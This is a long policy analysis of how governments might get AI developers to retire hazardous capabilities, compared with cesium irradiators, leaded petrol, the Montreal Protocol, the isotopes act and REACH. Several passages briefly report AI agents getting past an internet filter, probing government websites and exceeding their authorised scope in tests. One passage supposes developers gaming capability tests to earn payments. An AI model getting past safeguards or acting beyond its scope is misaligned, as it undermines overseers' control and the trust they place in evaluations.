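In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in 2024. The commitments included having testers attack models before release, sharing information about risks, and protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on about three quarters of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

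The companies' average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of them scored zero and the average was about 17 per cent. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, which does not fit the individual scores it describes.) This is a serious gap for retiring hazardous capabilities, because nobody can recall stolen weights.

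The scores measure disclosure, so they may understate what companies did. The companies promised to publish information under only one commitment, on public reporting, and some had good reason to keep their security arrangements secret. In other respects the scoring was generous. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio because they made no such models. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which also helps to advertise them. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the commitments had changed companies' behaviour.

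Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, averaged 74 per cent, and the other companies averaged 41 per cent. This is hard to compare with the Responsible Care result, which looks like the opposite, because King and Lenox measured improvement over time while Wang and colleagues measured companies only once. The forum's members are also among the largest developers, with the most staff to write safety documents.

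None of the eight commitments involved giving up a capability. The companies agreed to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force, so the voluntary stage had no end date.

Companies' own promises have gone further, but have proved easier to change. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge in February 2026 in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer that stops while a close rival continues loses ground, and the dangerous capability arrives at about the same time anyway. That reasoning is sound for a single developer, but every developer in a close race can use it, and if they all do, none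 of them pauses.

AI companies do sometimes restrict access to hazardous models voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview widely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The company gave access to a small number of critical-infrastructure providers and committed $100 million to help them strengthen their systems. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* observes that no regulator could have demanded this restraint and that the next company might choose differently. Unauthorised users reportedly gained access to the model within weeks.

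OpenAI stopped some of its work three times in the summer and autumn of 2026. It first paused some work for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it said it would pause all other training and tool use involving its most capable models. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, this came after an agent got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

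Shelving a flagship model weeks before its release is expensive, so these decisions are better evidence of restraint than any published policy. But all of them were suspensions, and OpenAI decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume. The training pauses also came after something had gone wrong. A company has stronger reasons of its own to stop when it cannot control its agents than to give up a capability that works as intended and is dangerous mainly when other people use it.

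The US government has meanwhile tried a voluntary arrangement. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told federal agencies to set up a classified test of advanced cyber skill within 60 days. As Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains, a developer can ask whether its model meets the threshold, and the head of the National Security Agency decides. The developer can then let federal evaluators use the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The developer does not have to wait for the evaluators to finish, and the government cannot block the release. OpenAI said within days that it would take part (Dent, *OpenAI Will Let The US Government Review Its AI Models Before Release*, 2026).

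Through this arrangement, officials could learn what an unreleased model can do, which is what they most need to know at the start. But it does not require anyone to act on the results, and because the test is classified, outsiders cannot judge whether a developer responded well. Later the same month, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline under a government order, which must have made other developers think compulsion was more likely.

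### Telling progress from delay

An official running a voluntary stage will receive many reports of progress, mostly from the companies themselves. One way to test these reports is to check the baseline. A developer's claim that it has halved a model's success rate at writing exploits means little if the comparison is with a version it already planned to replace. The official should have the capability measured on the day of the pledge, on the model then in service, and ask what the developer would have done without the pledge.

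It also matters who measures progress and how. GAO found that companies' reported releases of ammonium sulphate, a chemical in the same national register as the 33/50 chemicals, dropped from over 600 million pounds to under 18 million largely because EPA had changed its reporting instructions. An AI model's test score can likewise fall while its skill stays the same, because the model refuses more often or the test has changed. Evidence of progress would be a lower score the second time an outside tester runs the same hidden tasks, with safeguards off both times. New policies, committees and staff are not evidence of progress, though the companies may well need them. The White House Accord that six companies signed in September 2026 provides for outside auditors.

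A programme's total can look like success even when some firms have broken their pledges. Between 1990 and 1995, releases fell by 65 per cent among the 33/50 participants that kept their pledges but rose slightly among those that broke them. For AI, the official needs to list every developer known to have the capability, record what each has done, and watch most closely any that intends to publish its weights. If nine developers out of ten retire the capability, that may do little good if the tenth's model is just as capable and open to everyone.

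A company that is stalling keeps attending meetings but asks to reopen the definition, offers a study where it had promised a result, or asks for more time without having finished the previous step. A developer that is really trying can also miss a deadline, because nobody yet knows how to remove some capabilities reliably. But it can usually show failed attempts and the data from them, and it will often accept an outside engineer. Braithwaite distinguishes the two as the calculating manager and the incompetent one, and the official needs to work out which one they are dealing with before deciding what to do next.

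Governments cause some delay themselves by leaving future requirements unclear. In the early 1990s EPA offered factories six extra years to meet future air-pollution standards if they made deep cuts early, and fewer than 10 per cent of those eligible took part. Industry representatives told GAO that one reason was reluctance to spend heavily on equipment before they knew what the final rules would require. A developer has the same excuse for waiting if the government threatens a mandate without saying what it would contain. Officials can remove this excuse by publishing a draft of the mandate during the voluntary stage. The developer's response to the draft is also informative, because a developer that is already retiring the capability has little to lose from a rule that binds its competitors too, and should be willing to support one.

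## Using incentives before compulsion

A government can offer incentives to developers who will not retire a hazardous capability without them. The best-measured example involving a dangerous technology is an American programme that pays hospitals to give up machines containing radioactive cesium.

### Paying hospitals to give up cesium

Hospitals irradiate some blood before transfusing it, because a donor's white cells can attack a patient whose immune system is too weak to destroy them, and doctors can do very little once that begins. For decades the standard machine used cesium-137, usually as a pressed powder in steel capsules behind a heavy lead shield. *Push to purge cesium irradiators gains momentum* (Physics Today, 2017) compares the powder to talcum. Powder that fine would suit a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. Such a bomb would probably kill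 few people, but owners might have to demolish nearby buildings, and the cleanup could take years. *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (Iliopulos and Boyd) puts the damage at tens of billions of dollars, while *An Analysis of Several National Approaches to Alternative Technologies for Radioactive Sources* (Bieniawski, Iliopulos and Nalabandian, 2017) puts the cleanup alone at hundreds of billions. Both estimates come from people working with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that campaigns to replace the machines.

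An X-ray machine does the same job as a cesium machine and emits no radiation when switched off. American regulators approved the first one for irradiating blood in 1999, but the early models broke down so often that several blood banks bought a spare. A redesigned X-ray tube, approved in 2009, was much more reliable. The National Academies' *Radioactive Sources* (2021), a review by an expert committee, treats the two technologies as equivalent for this use. An X-ray machine costs about $270,000, and a new cesium machine costs between $200,000 and $350,000.

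Even so, a hospital with a working cesium machine had little reason to replace it. An earlier Academies panel had recommended in 2008 that the United States eliminate the machines, and argued that the government would have to intervene because their owners did not bear the social cost of the risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees the licensing of radioactive materials, asked for better security but not for replacement. New York City's health department surveyed the people responsible for 32 machines and found that the main obstacle to replacement was the cost of buying and maintaining a new device and disposing of the old one. Many hospital administrators also did not understand how much they might owe if somebody stole the cesium.

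In 2014 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, began offering to help hospitals pay to replace cesium irradiators with X-ray machines. According to the NNSA's *Cesium Irradiator Replacement Project*, a participating hospital gets free removal and disposal of its old machine, which saves it at least $500,000, and up to half the price of an X-ray machine. The hospital receives the money only after the old machine has left. On these figures, a hospital that would otherwise pay about $770,000 for replacement and disposal pays about $135,000, and disposal accounts for nearly four fifths of the saving. Older estimates put disposal at $100,000 to $200,000, which would make the two parts of the offer roughly equal in value.

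Congress set a goal of eliminating cesium blood irradiators by the end of 2027, but hospitals can still refuse to give theirs up. By 2021 the programme had helped to remove 165 machines, including some used for research, and another 150 were awaiting removal. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Making America safer* (2026) reported in February that 94 per cent of the country's cesium blood irradiators were gone or under contract for removal. In April, South Carolina became the thirteenth state or territory with no cesium irradiators of any kind, according to Nuclear News' *Last of Cs-137 irradiators removed from South Carolina* (2026).

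This is a very good result for a voluntary programme, although the machines under contract have not yet been removed from hospitals. The remaining 6 per cent may amount to two or three dozen machines, since estimates of the national total in 2017 and 2018 ranged from about 400 to 550. Any number of attackers could use a single remaining copy of an AI model, whereas a thief can steal only one of these machines at a time.

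It is harder to tell how much of the result the payments caused. The National Academies call them a major contributor, and many hospitals switched after the programme began. But the better X-ray tube had arrived only five years earlier, and nobody kept a good national count of hospitals that switched without help. Japan replaced more than 80 per cent of its cesium blood irradiators over about 20 years without a legal requirement. Its hospitals wanted to avoid expensive safety rules, and the public became more afraid of radioactivity after the Fukushima accident.

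Financial incentives also needed a lot of practical support. Three years into the American programme, hospitals still used cesium machines for about three quarters of the blood they irradiated. New York's health department held workshops, arranged visits to hospitals that had already switched, and brought institutions together to compare suppliers. The University of California required each campus to state in writing whether it would remove, replace or keep each machine, and promised researchers that the money for the switch would not come from their grants. Researchers could keep the old machine beside the new one for up to a year to compare results. Mount Sinai Hospital in New York took nine years to complete its switch.

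Removal also carries risks. In May 2019, contractors removing an irradiator at the University of Washington broke open its cesium source and contaminated the building. HSToday's summary of a GAO audit reports that the accident shows that costs could run from millions to billions of dollars, that insurance would cover little of this, and that the federal government might have to help pay.

### What France and Norway required

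Norway acted faster and, at least in the one case with published costs, paid its hospitals nothing towards the change. Its radiation regulator imposed security rules on cesium blood irradiators in 2006, but the number of machines did not fall, because hospitals needed irradiated blood and had no good alternative. In July 2011 a terrorist killed 77 people in two attacks. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Blood Irradiation*, his manifesto and a government study of what a dirty bomb would cost influenced the decision to phase out cesium.

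The regulator, Statens strålevern, already had the legal power it needed. *Norway is phasing out gamma based blood irradiators* (Øvergaard and Saxebøl) explains that Norwegian rules require X-rays in place of radioactive sources wherever the change is practicable. The regulator announced that it would not approve new cesium machines without very special reasons, and that it no longer considered the use of existing ones justified without strong grounds (Statens strålevern, 2013).

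The compulsion was real. Ramberg (2018), in *Lessons Learned from Converting a Cs-137 Blood Irradiator*, describes how it reached St. Olav University Hospital, where she was head of radiation protection. The hospital had planned to replace its machine in 2017. In 2014 the regulator told it to start that year, and when the hospital asked for an exemption until the end of 2016, the authorities refused and set a deadline of 1 July 2015. The cesium machine left on 11 June, and its replacement was working two days later. By the end of 2015 the country had replaced all 13 of its machines. (Øvergaard and Saxebøl had counted 12.)

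The new machine at St. Olav cost $541,000 under the contract, after a bulk discount, and the building work added $90,000 to $117,000. Disposal cost about $75,000, though the contract price may have included it. Officials had told the hospital that somebody else would pay, but it had to cover everything itself and postpone other investments. If every hospital paid the same price, Norway spent about $7 million on the machines alone.

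France applied pressure through licensing. Its nuclear safety regulator, ASN, says that in 2009 it began a policy of gradually replacing blood irradiators that contained radioactive sources. On 1 November 2015, 5 of the country's 30 blood irradiators still contained such sources, and ASN later reported that by 2017 all 29 then in use were X-ray machines. Bieniawski and colleagues instead describe a ten-year plan that began in 2006 and replaced 30 cesium machines, but they may have mistaken the size of the whole fleet for the number replaced.

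French law requires an operator to use a lower-risk technology if one is available on technically and economically acceptable terms, and ASN can refuse or decline to extend a licence on this ground. Bieniawski and colleagues report that ASN made the owners of cesium blood irradiators prove that they still needed them, after talks with the main users had concluded that X-rays would do the job at an acceptable cost. France's total spending is unclear. The main user, the French Blood Service, is a public body, and it was seeking suppliers of X-ray irradiators again in December 2024, according to the public tender notice *Fourniture de systèmes d'irradiation de PSL et de cellules* (BOAMP, 2024).

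Norway took about two years from announcement to completion and France seven or more, while the United States has taken twelve years and not quite finished. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of compulsion, because Norway had only 13 machines, all in a largely public health service, while the United States had hundreds with many different owners. Still, it suggests that paying owners wins their consent but does not speed up retirement. If the danger is urgent and an equivalent substitute is already on sale, an order backed by public money would probably work better than either the voluntary American offer or the Norwegian order, which left owners to pay.

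### Where payment did not help

All these countries had an equivalent substitute, and progress is much slower without one. American laboratories had replaced only about a quarter of their research irradiators by 2019, partly because each researcher had to show that X-rays gave results comparable with those from years of earlier experiments. The National Academies found little progress in well logging, where oil and gas companies lower radioactive sources into boreholes to study the rock, and none in replacing the cesium that technicians use to calibrate radiation instruments. The number of high-risk sources in the United States rose by about 30 per cent over twelve years while the NNSA was removing irradiators, so paying owners to retire one use evidently did not stop the others from growing.

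The committee also warned against pushing a substitute on people who cannot use it. Some poorer countries replaced cobalt cancer-treatment machines with accelerators they lacked the staff and infrastructure to run, and patients got worse care.

The committee thought high disposal costs might stop owners from switching, which supports the NNSA's free removal. But if buyers expect the government to remove the next dangerous machine for free, they have less reason to avoid buying it. The committee therefore recommended that owners of newly licensed sources set aside enough money for disposal. According to the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority's *Implementation of the IAEA Code of Conduct* (2013), Norway's regulator can already require a financial guarantee or a return scheme as a condition of a licence. Bieniawski and colleagues would end routine subsidies for disposal once commercial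 services exist.

The American offer avoided the worst form of this problem because hospitals do not make cesium machines, and buying one for $300,000 to get $135,000 off an X-ray machine would lose money. But an AI developer can create the hazard itself.

### Trading the right to use lead

Incentives can also operate inside a mandate, as they did when the United States removed lead from petrol. Refiners added lead to make engines run smoothly, but it is poisonous and particularly harmful to children's brains. From November 1982, the EPA limited refiners to an average of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol and let them trade credits for unused lead. A refinery that made 100 million gallons at 0.8 grams per gallon could sell credits for the 30 million grams it hadn't used. The buyer could then make 100 million gallons at 1.4 grams, and the two refineries together would still average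 1.1.

EPA cut the lead limit to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and to 0.1 grams in January 1986, a reduction of 91 per cent in total within about six months. It also let refiners save credits during 1985 and use or sell them until the end of 1987. This gave refineries that could change their equipment quickly a reason to do so early, and let slower ones buy credits while they made the change. More than half of refineries traded, and EPA expected saved credits alone to cut the industry's costs by over $200 million. Some companies claimed credits they had not earned, even though lead is easy to measure.

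Congress then banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1 January 1996. By 1995 it made up only 0.6 per cent of petrol sales, so the ban cost little and met little resistance. Much of the decline came about because new cars had needed unleaded petrol since the mid-1970s to protect their catalytic converters. Small piston-engined aircraft kept their leaded fuel because they had no approved substitute.

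The kind of trading used to phase out leaded gasoline would suit the retirement of AI capabilities badly. The harm from lead depends roughly on the total amount used, so it matters little which refinery uses it, whereas attackers need only one developer that has kept an intrusion capability. The order of events does carry over, though. The government first set the limit and the dates by law, and used the market only to share out the cost.

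### Incentives open to governments for AI

Governments have used few of these tools on AI and none of them, so far, to retire a hazardous capability.

| Incentive | Who pays | Status for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement conditions | Government, through less choice or higher prices | Tried for other purposes |
| Liability rules | Developer, after harm occurs | Ordinary law applies; strict liability for catastrophes only proposed |
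| Insurance | Developer, through premiums | On sale for ordinary losses; compulsory catastrophe cover only proposed |
| Payment for lost revenue | Taxpayers | Only proposed |
| Levy on continued use | Developers that keep the capability | Only proposed |
| Funding of safer substitutes | Taxpayers | Tried for cyber defence |

Procurement conditions are the easiest incentive to introduce, because a government can usually decide what it buys without a new law. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his standards of truthfulness and political neutrality, so the United States has already made model behaviour a condition of purchase. A condition aimed at retirement would have to cover everything a supplier sells, or the developer could remove the hazardous capability from the government's version and keep selling it to everyone else. Norway bars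 hospitals from buying radioactive sources from vendors that refuse to handle their disposal. An AI contract could similarly require the supplier to delete a model's weights when its service ends. The approach is weakest for cyberattack skills, since military and intelligence agencies are among the customers most likely to want them.

Liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so in theory they give up any capability whose expected damage exceeds its profit. This fails when the damage exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a capability earns a developer $100 million a year and carries a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of an attack that costs society $200 billion. The expected harm is $200 million a year, so the developer ought to retire the capability. But a company worth $20 billion can lose at most $20 billion, which makes its expected liability only $20 million a year. The developer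 keeps the capability because it earns more than that.

Victims would also have to show which model had helped the attacker. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply from December 2026, treat software as a product and ease the burden of proof in complex cases. However, they mainly cover injury and property damage to individuals. The New York survey also suggests that liability has no effect on owners who do not know about it.

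Insurance could correct some of this. An insurer that has to pay for a disaster will inspect the developer and charge more for a dangerous model, and the premium falls due every year whether or not anything goes wrong. But insurers tend to exclude the losses that matter most here. In 2017 no insurer offered hospitals cover against a dirty bomb made from a stolen irradiator. Some insurers sell policies for errors by AI systems, but since January 2026 American insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI. A government could make catastrophe cover compulsory, but if no insurer will sell it, the requirement amounts to a ban. If the government covers the largest losses to start a market, taxpayers take on that risk and the developer has less reason to retire a hazardous capability.

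Direct payment for lost revenue would change a developer's behaviour most reliably, but it is also the most dangerous incentive. The developer in the earlier example would lose $1 billion by retiring a capability and would give up only $50 million to avoid a 5 per cent chance of an order, so the government would need to pay it about $950 million. If the chance of an order rose to 50 per cent, $500 million would be enough. Payment works only if developers receive no compensation for retiring a capability under an order, because a developer that expects the full amount either way loses nothing by waiting.

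Payment can also encourage companies to produce the hazard. Under the Kyoto climate treaty, factories that made a refrigerant earned carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product that is a powerful greenhouse gas. The credits were worth so much that some plants had a reason to make more refrigerant just to have more HFC-23 to destroy. The EU stopped accepting those credits in its carbon market in 2013. An AI developer could similarly train a hazardous skill it had no plan to sell, or maximize its model's score on the test that set the payment. It could also take the money and let the skill return in its next model.

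A government that pays anyway should pay only for retiring capabilities that outside testers measured before it announced the offer. It should also spread the payments over several years and stop them if a later model regains the capability. The NNSA can pay once a truck has taken away a numbered machine, but there is no comparable point at which a government can be sure a capability is gone from an AI model.

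A levy on developers that keep the capability can give them the same incentive to retire it as a payment would, without rewarding anyone for building it. In the earlier example of two developers selling an intrusion tool, each gains 25 by continuing to sell when its rival has retired the tool, so each would need a payment of more than 25 to retire it whatever the other did. A levy just above 25 on any developer still selling the tool gives both the same reason to stop, and neither pays once both have stopped. However, the levy requires a law and a reliable test of who still has the capability. It also cannot reach a developer abroad, and a rich company may choose to pay it and keep the capability.

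Governments can fund safer substitutes with less risk of this kind, and the cesium programme shows why they should start early. Developing a new technology to replace a radioactive source often takes more than a decade, and New York's safety officers still distrusted X-ray machines because early models had broken down. In AI, the US defence research agency DARPA ran a competition from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and repair software flaws automatically, and had the finalists publish their code. These systems give defenders some of what they would lose if a general model's attack skills were removed. They are only partial substitutes, since finding a flaw also helps attackers. Users will want proof that a replacement works as well as the original, so governments should also fund tests comparing the two. An official could certify that the substitute is ready before any deadline takes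 effect.

Governments can also make a capability expensive to keep by requiring strong protection for the weights of any model that has it, and lifting the requirement when the developer retires the capability. Strict rules helped to push Japanese hospitals towards X-rays. In Norway, security rules had no such effect until a good substitute existed, so governments should not expect them to end a capability that customers cannot replace. The rules would still reduce the risk of theft while the developer decides whether to retire the capability.

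Any offer of money should shrink over time and end on a fixed date. Germany used this approach to close hard-coal power stations from 2020. It held auctions in which owners bid for payments to shut down, and it lowered the maximum price in later rounds. The same law allowed it to eventually order the remaining plants to close without compensation, so owners who waited could expect less money or none. AI developers would face the same choice if the government published the last payment date together with the retirement order that would follow it.

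## Writing the roadmap and the reviews

An owner who knows when the payments end also needs to know what to do next, by when, and what happens if it does nothing. A roadmap is a published schedule of these steps, deadlines and consequences. Reviews are scheduled assessments at which the government can tighten, relax, extend or end the roadmap's measures.

A working roadmap has seven parts. An inventory lists the hazard wherever it exists and names who has it. A baseline records how large the hazard was at the start, so that nobody can take credit for earlier changes. Dated milestones split the work into steps small enough to check, and an independent assessor decides whether the owner has met each one. Exemptions let some uses continue because they have no substitute, and expire unless someone renews them. The roadmap also states the consequence of missing a date, which Congress did not do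 when it set its goal of eliminating cesium blood irradiators by the end of 2027. It also needs a rule for restoring the capability if it turns out not to have been hazardous.

Three laws that have been in force for years combine these parts in different ways. They differ most in what happens when nobody makes a decision.

### The Montreal Protocol

Countries adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Each member country reports how much of every listed chemical it produces, imports and exports. The first schedule was modest. It required members to hold their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then reduce it to 80 per cent of that level from mid-1993 and 50 per cent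 from mid-1998.

The treaty also gave members a way to tighten the schedule. Article 6 of UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* requires them to assess the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990. Separate panels of outside experts first report on the science of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the technology and cost of substitutes. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), hundreds of scientists contribute to the scientific report.

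After an assessment, any proposal to change the schedule must reach members six months before they meet. Under Article 2, they try to reach consensus and, as a last resort, can adopt the change by a two-thirds majority vote. The change then binds every member, and no national parliament has to ratify it. In 1990 members used this procedure to require a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Rich countries therefore had to stop using CFCs more than two years before the original treaty would have required them to halve their use.

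Many adjustments are much smaller. Some users had switched from CFCs to HCFCs, which do less damage, and the treaty capped each country's HCFC use at its 1989 level plus a percentage of its 1989 CFC use. University of Oregon's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records that members lowered that percentage from 3.1 to 2.8 on the basis of the Article 6 assessments. A country that had used 100,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1989 lost 300 tonnes of its HCFC allowance, with tonnes weighted by damage.

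Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The same division would suit AI. Reviewers could raise or lower a test threshold and bring a date forward, but only the legislature could add a new capability to the list.

A company that still needed CFCs after the deadline had to persuade its government to nominate the use as essential. The technology panel then examined whether health, safety or the functioning of society depended on it, and whether a feasible substitute existed. If the members agreed, they approved a fixed quantity for a fixed period. Makers of asthma inhalers, the main example, had to submit new evidence for each approval, and the approved amounts shrank as CFC-free inhalers came onto the market.

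One exemption in the treaty had no end date. It covered chemicals that factories use as raw material, or feedstock, for other chemicals, because experts thought that only about 0.5 per cent escaped and that production would fall. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Communications* that found that feedstock use instead grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 per cent now escapes. At current rates, this could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years. Both assumptions were reasonable in 1987, but nobody had to defend them again, as the inhaler makers had to defend theirs.

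Poorer countries could delay the CFC controls by ten years, and a fund that richer members pay into helped them with the cost of switching. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat, although $335 million of that was unspent money from earlier years.

The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from them, and from 1993 could not export CFCs to them, unless the outsider showed that it was keeping to the same limits. A country that refused to join therefore risked losing suppliers and customers, which is probably one reason every country has now ratified the treaty. A similar rule for AI could keep a holdout's models out of participating countries' markets. It would work less well, because people can download a model without passing through customs.

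A member country that cannot stop producing a chemical by the deadline must stop exporting used and recycled stocks of it, according to the treaty text in the University of Oregon's collection. This makes it harder to pass off new production as recycled. The treaty's most serious test was Russia, which announced in 1995 that it would miss the 1996 deadline for CFCs. Other members restricted Russia's exports while donors helped pay to close its plants, and Russia stopped producing CFCs in 2000.

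The Ozone Secretariat credits the Montreal Protocol with phasing out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. That is a better measure of success than the size of the ozone hole in any one year. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, and that the 2026 hole was the largest in ten years because of unusual winds over the Antarctic. Reviewers of an AI roadmap would have the same problem if they counted attacks, because a year with few attacks could be luck. They should mainly measure whether developers still have the hazardous capability.

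Reports from members are not always reliable either. The treaty now covers HFC-23, the by-product that some factories once had an incentive to make because they could earn credits for destroying it. The amount scientists detect in the air still does not match what countries report. Atmospheric measurements provide an independent check on those reports. No comparable check exists for AI models on a private server, so an assessor has to test the models directly.

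### The isotopes act

The American Medical Isotopes Production Act of 2012 dealt with a hazardous production method that patients depended on. Hospitals scan hearts and bones with a radioactive substance that they obtain from molybdenum-99, which nobody can stockpile because it loses half its radioactivity in less than three days. Several major producers made molybdenum-99 by irradiating highly enriched uranium, some of it from the United States, and a thief could use that uranium in a bomb.

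The National Academies' *Molybdenum-99 for Medical Imaging* (2016) reprints the act. The act first required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to report within a year where previously exported highly enriched uranium was, whether the recipients had used it as promised, and whether it was safe from theft. The Department of Energy shared the cost of projects to make molybdenum-99 without highly enriched uranium, and a scientific committee reviewed progress every year. After seven years, on 2 January 2020, the commission was to lose its power to license further exports for making medical isotopes.

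Officials could postpone that date by up to six years, but only if the Secretary of Energy certified that other sources supplied too little molybdenum-99 and that exporting uranium was the most effective temporary way to get more. The ban could take effect only after the Secretaries of Energy and of Health and Human Services had jointly certified that American patients would have enough molybdenum-99.

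In November 2019 the department asked the public for evidence. A professional society for nuclear medicine replied that supplies had run short at least three times in two years and that patients' procedures had been postponed or cancelled, FreightWaves reported. The Secretary then certified a shortage. The Department of Energy's *Exports of U.S-Origin Highly Enriched Uranium for Medical Isotope Production* (2020) shows that he used no more than two of the six years available and promised periodic reviews of the market.

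The department kept to that timetable. In December 2021, after an outside firm analysed the market, the two secretaries certified that there was enough supply, and the ban took effect on 2 January 2022. Three of the four large producers were by then using low-enriched uranium, which is much harder to use in a weapon. The fourth, in Belgium, still used some highly enriched uranium and was due to finish converting that year, according to the Department of Energy's *Exports of U.S.-Origin Highly Enriched Uranium (HEU) for Medical Isotope Production* (2021). It finished in March 2023. The officials acted before the last producer had converted because the law required only that patients would have enough supply.

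An industry could easily have turned this power to delay into a permanent exemption. The act probably helped prevent that by allowing only one reason for delay, making officials develop the certification in public, and capping the total extension. But the ban depended on the secretaries' signatures, and the act set no penalty for withholding them, so exports could have continued if the secretaries had certified nothing.

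The act also dealt only with uranium exported for isotope production, not with the highly enriched fuel used by the Belgian reactor that irradiates the material. Nuclear Engineering International's *Belgium's IRE moves to 100% low enriched uranium* reported that the reactor was expected to switch fuel in 2026.

Congress made the rule for resuming exports stricter than the rule for delaying the ban. In a critical shortage, exports can resume for up to 12 months if the Secretary certifies that they are the only effective temporary remedy and Congress passes a resolution agreeing. The test for a delay was whether exports were the "most effective" remedy.

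This design would suit an AI capability that defenders need. Officials could set a date for retiring a model's attack skills and postpone it for a limited time if the automated repair tools were not ready. The law should require the retirement to go ahead unless officials postpone it.

### REACH authorization

REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, dates from 2006 and requires users to argue for an exemption. Officials first put a chemical of very high concern, such as one that causes cancer, on a list of candidates. If they later move it to the authorization list, they give it a "sunset date", after which nobody may use it or sell it for use without permission. Anyone who wants to continue must apply by a deadline that is usually at least 18 months before the sunset date.

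The applicant can seek permission by arguing that it controls the risk adequately. For many of the most dangerous chemicals, that option is unavailable, and the applicant must show that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. The EU chemicals agency invites outsiders to submit information about alternatives, which matters because a company that wants to keep its chemical has little reason to look for them. Two expert committees then give opinions, and the European Commission decides. Every authorization has a review date, commonly after 4, 7 or 12 years, and the holder must make its case again 18 months before that date.

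The European Commission allowed a company to keep selling yellow and red lead-based pigments for uses such as road marking. Sweden, where alternatives were in use, challenged the decision in court. The EU's General Court annulled the permission in 2019, holding that an applicant has not met its burden of proof if real uncertainty remains about whether alternatives exist. The Court of Justice upheld the result in 2021.

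The system's weakness is delay. A company that applies on time can usually continue past the sunset date until the Commission decides. The sunset date for chromium trioxide, a carcinogen used in metal plating, was September 2017. The Commission did not decide on one large joint application until December 2020, and the Court of Justice annulled most of that decision in April 2023. So platers relying on the application could keep using the chemical for more than five years past the sunset date without an authorization that would hold up in court.

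Like REACH, an AI law should make developers justify keeping a hazardous capability, because they know more than officials do about what their models can do and who uses them. But it could not copy REACH's treatment of pending applications, because five years of extra use might cover the whole commercial life of a model and several successors. If the assessor needs more time, the law could allow one short extension, with access limited to vetted users.

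Each law therefore has a different default. Under the Montreal Protocol, a cut takes effect on its date unless the members act to change it. Under the isotopes act, exports continued until two officials signed. Under REACH, use stops unless a company has applied, and if it has, use continues until the Commission decides. For a capability that could do serious harm and that few people need, the Montreal default seems best.

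### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to four layers of control, as set out in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattack, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
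2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any faults.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure that faults are fixed.

The accord had no deadlines until officials met the companies on 3 December and set some. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards, and its board committee is to have met to review compliance.

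These dates are an improvement, because anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor. But the order is odd, because the auditors arrive up to a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, and the board committees may meet before those standards are finished. The commitments also vary in strength. In the White House wording that Reuters quotes, the companies "committed" to having standards but only "will aim to" have the board committees meet.

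Of the seven parts, the accord has milestones and a version of an assessor. But each company hires its own assessor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass while meeting quite different standards. The published terms include no inventory of models or capabilities and no baseline, so a later review would have nothing to compare its results with. The accord needs no exemptions or restoration rule because it does not require anyone to give up a capability.

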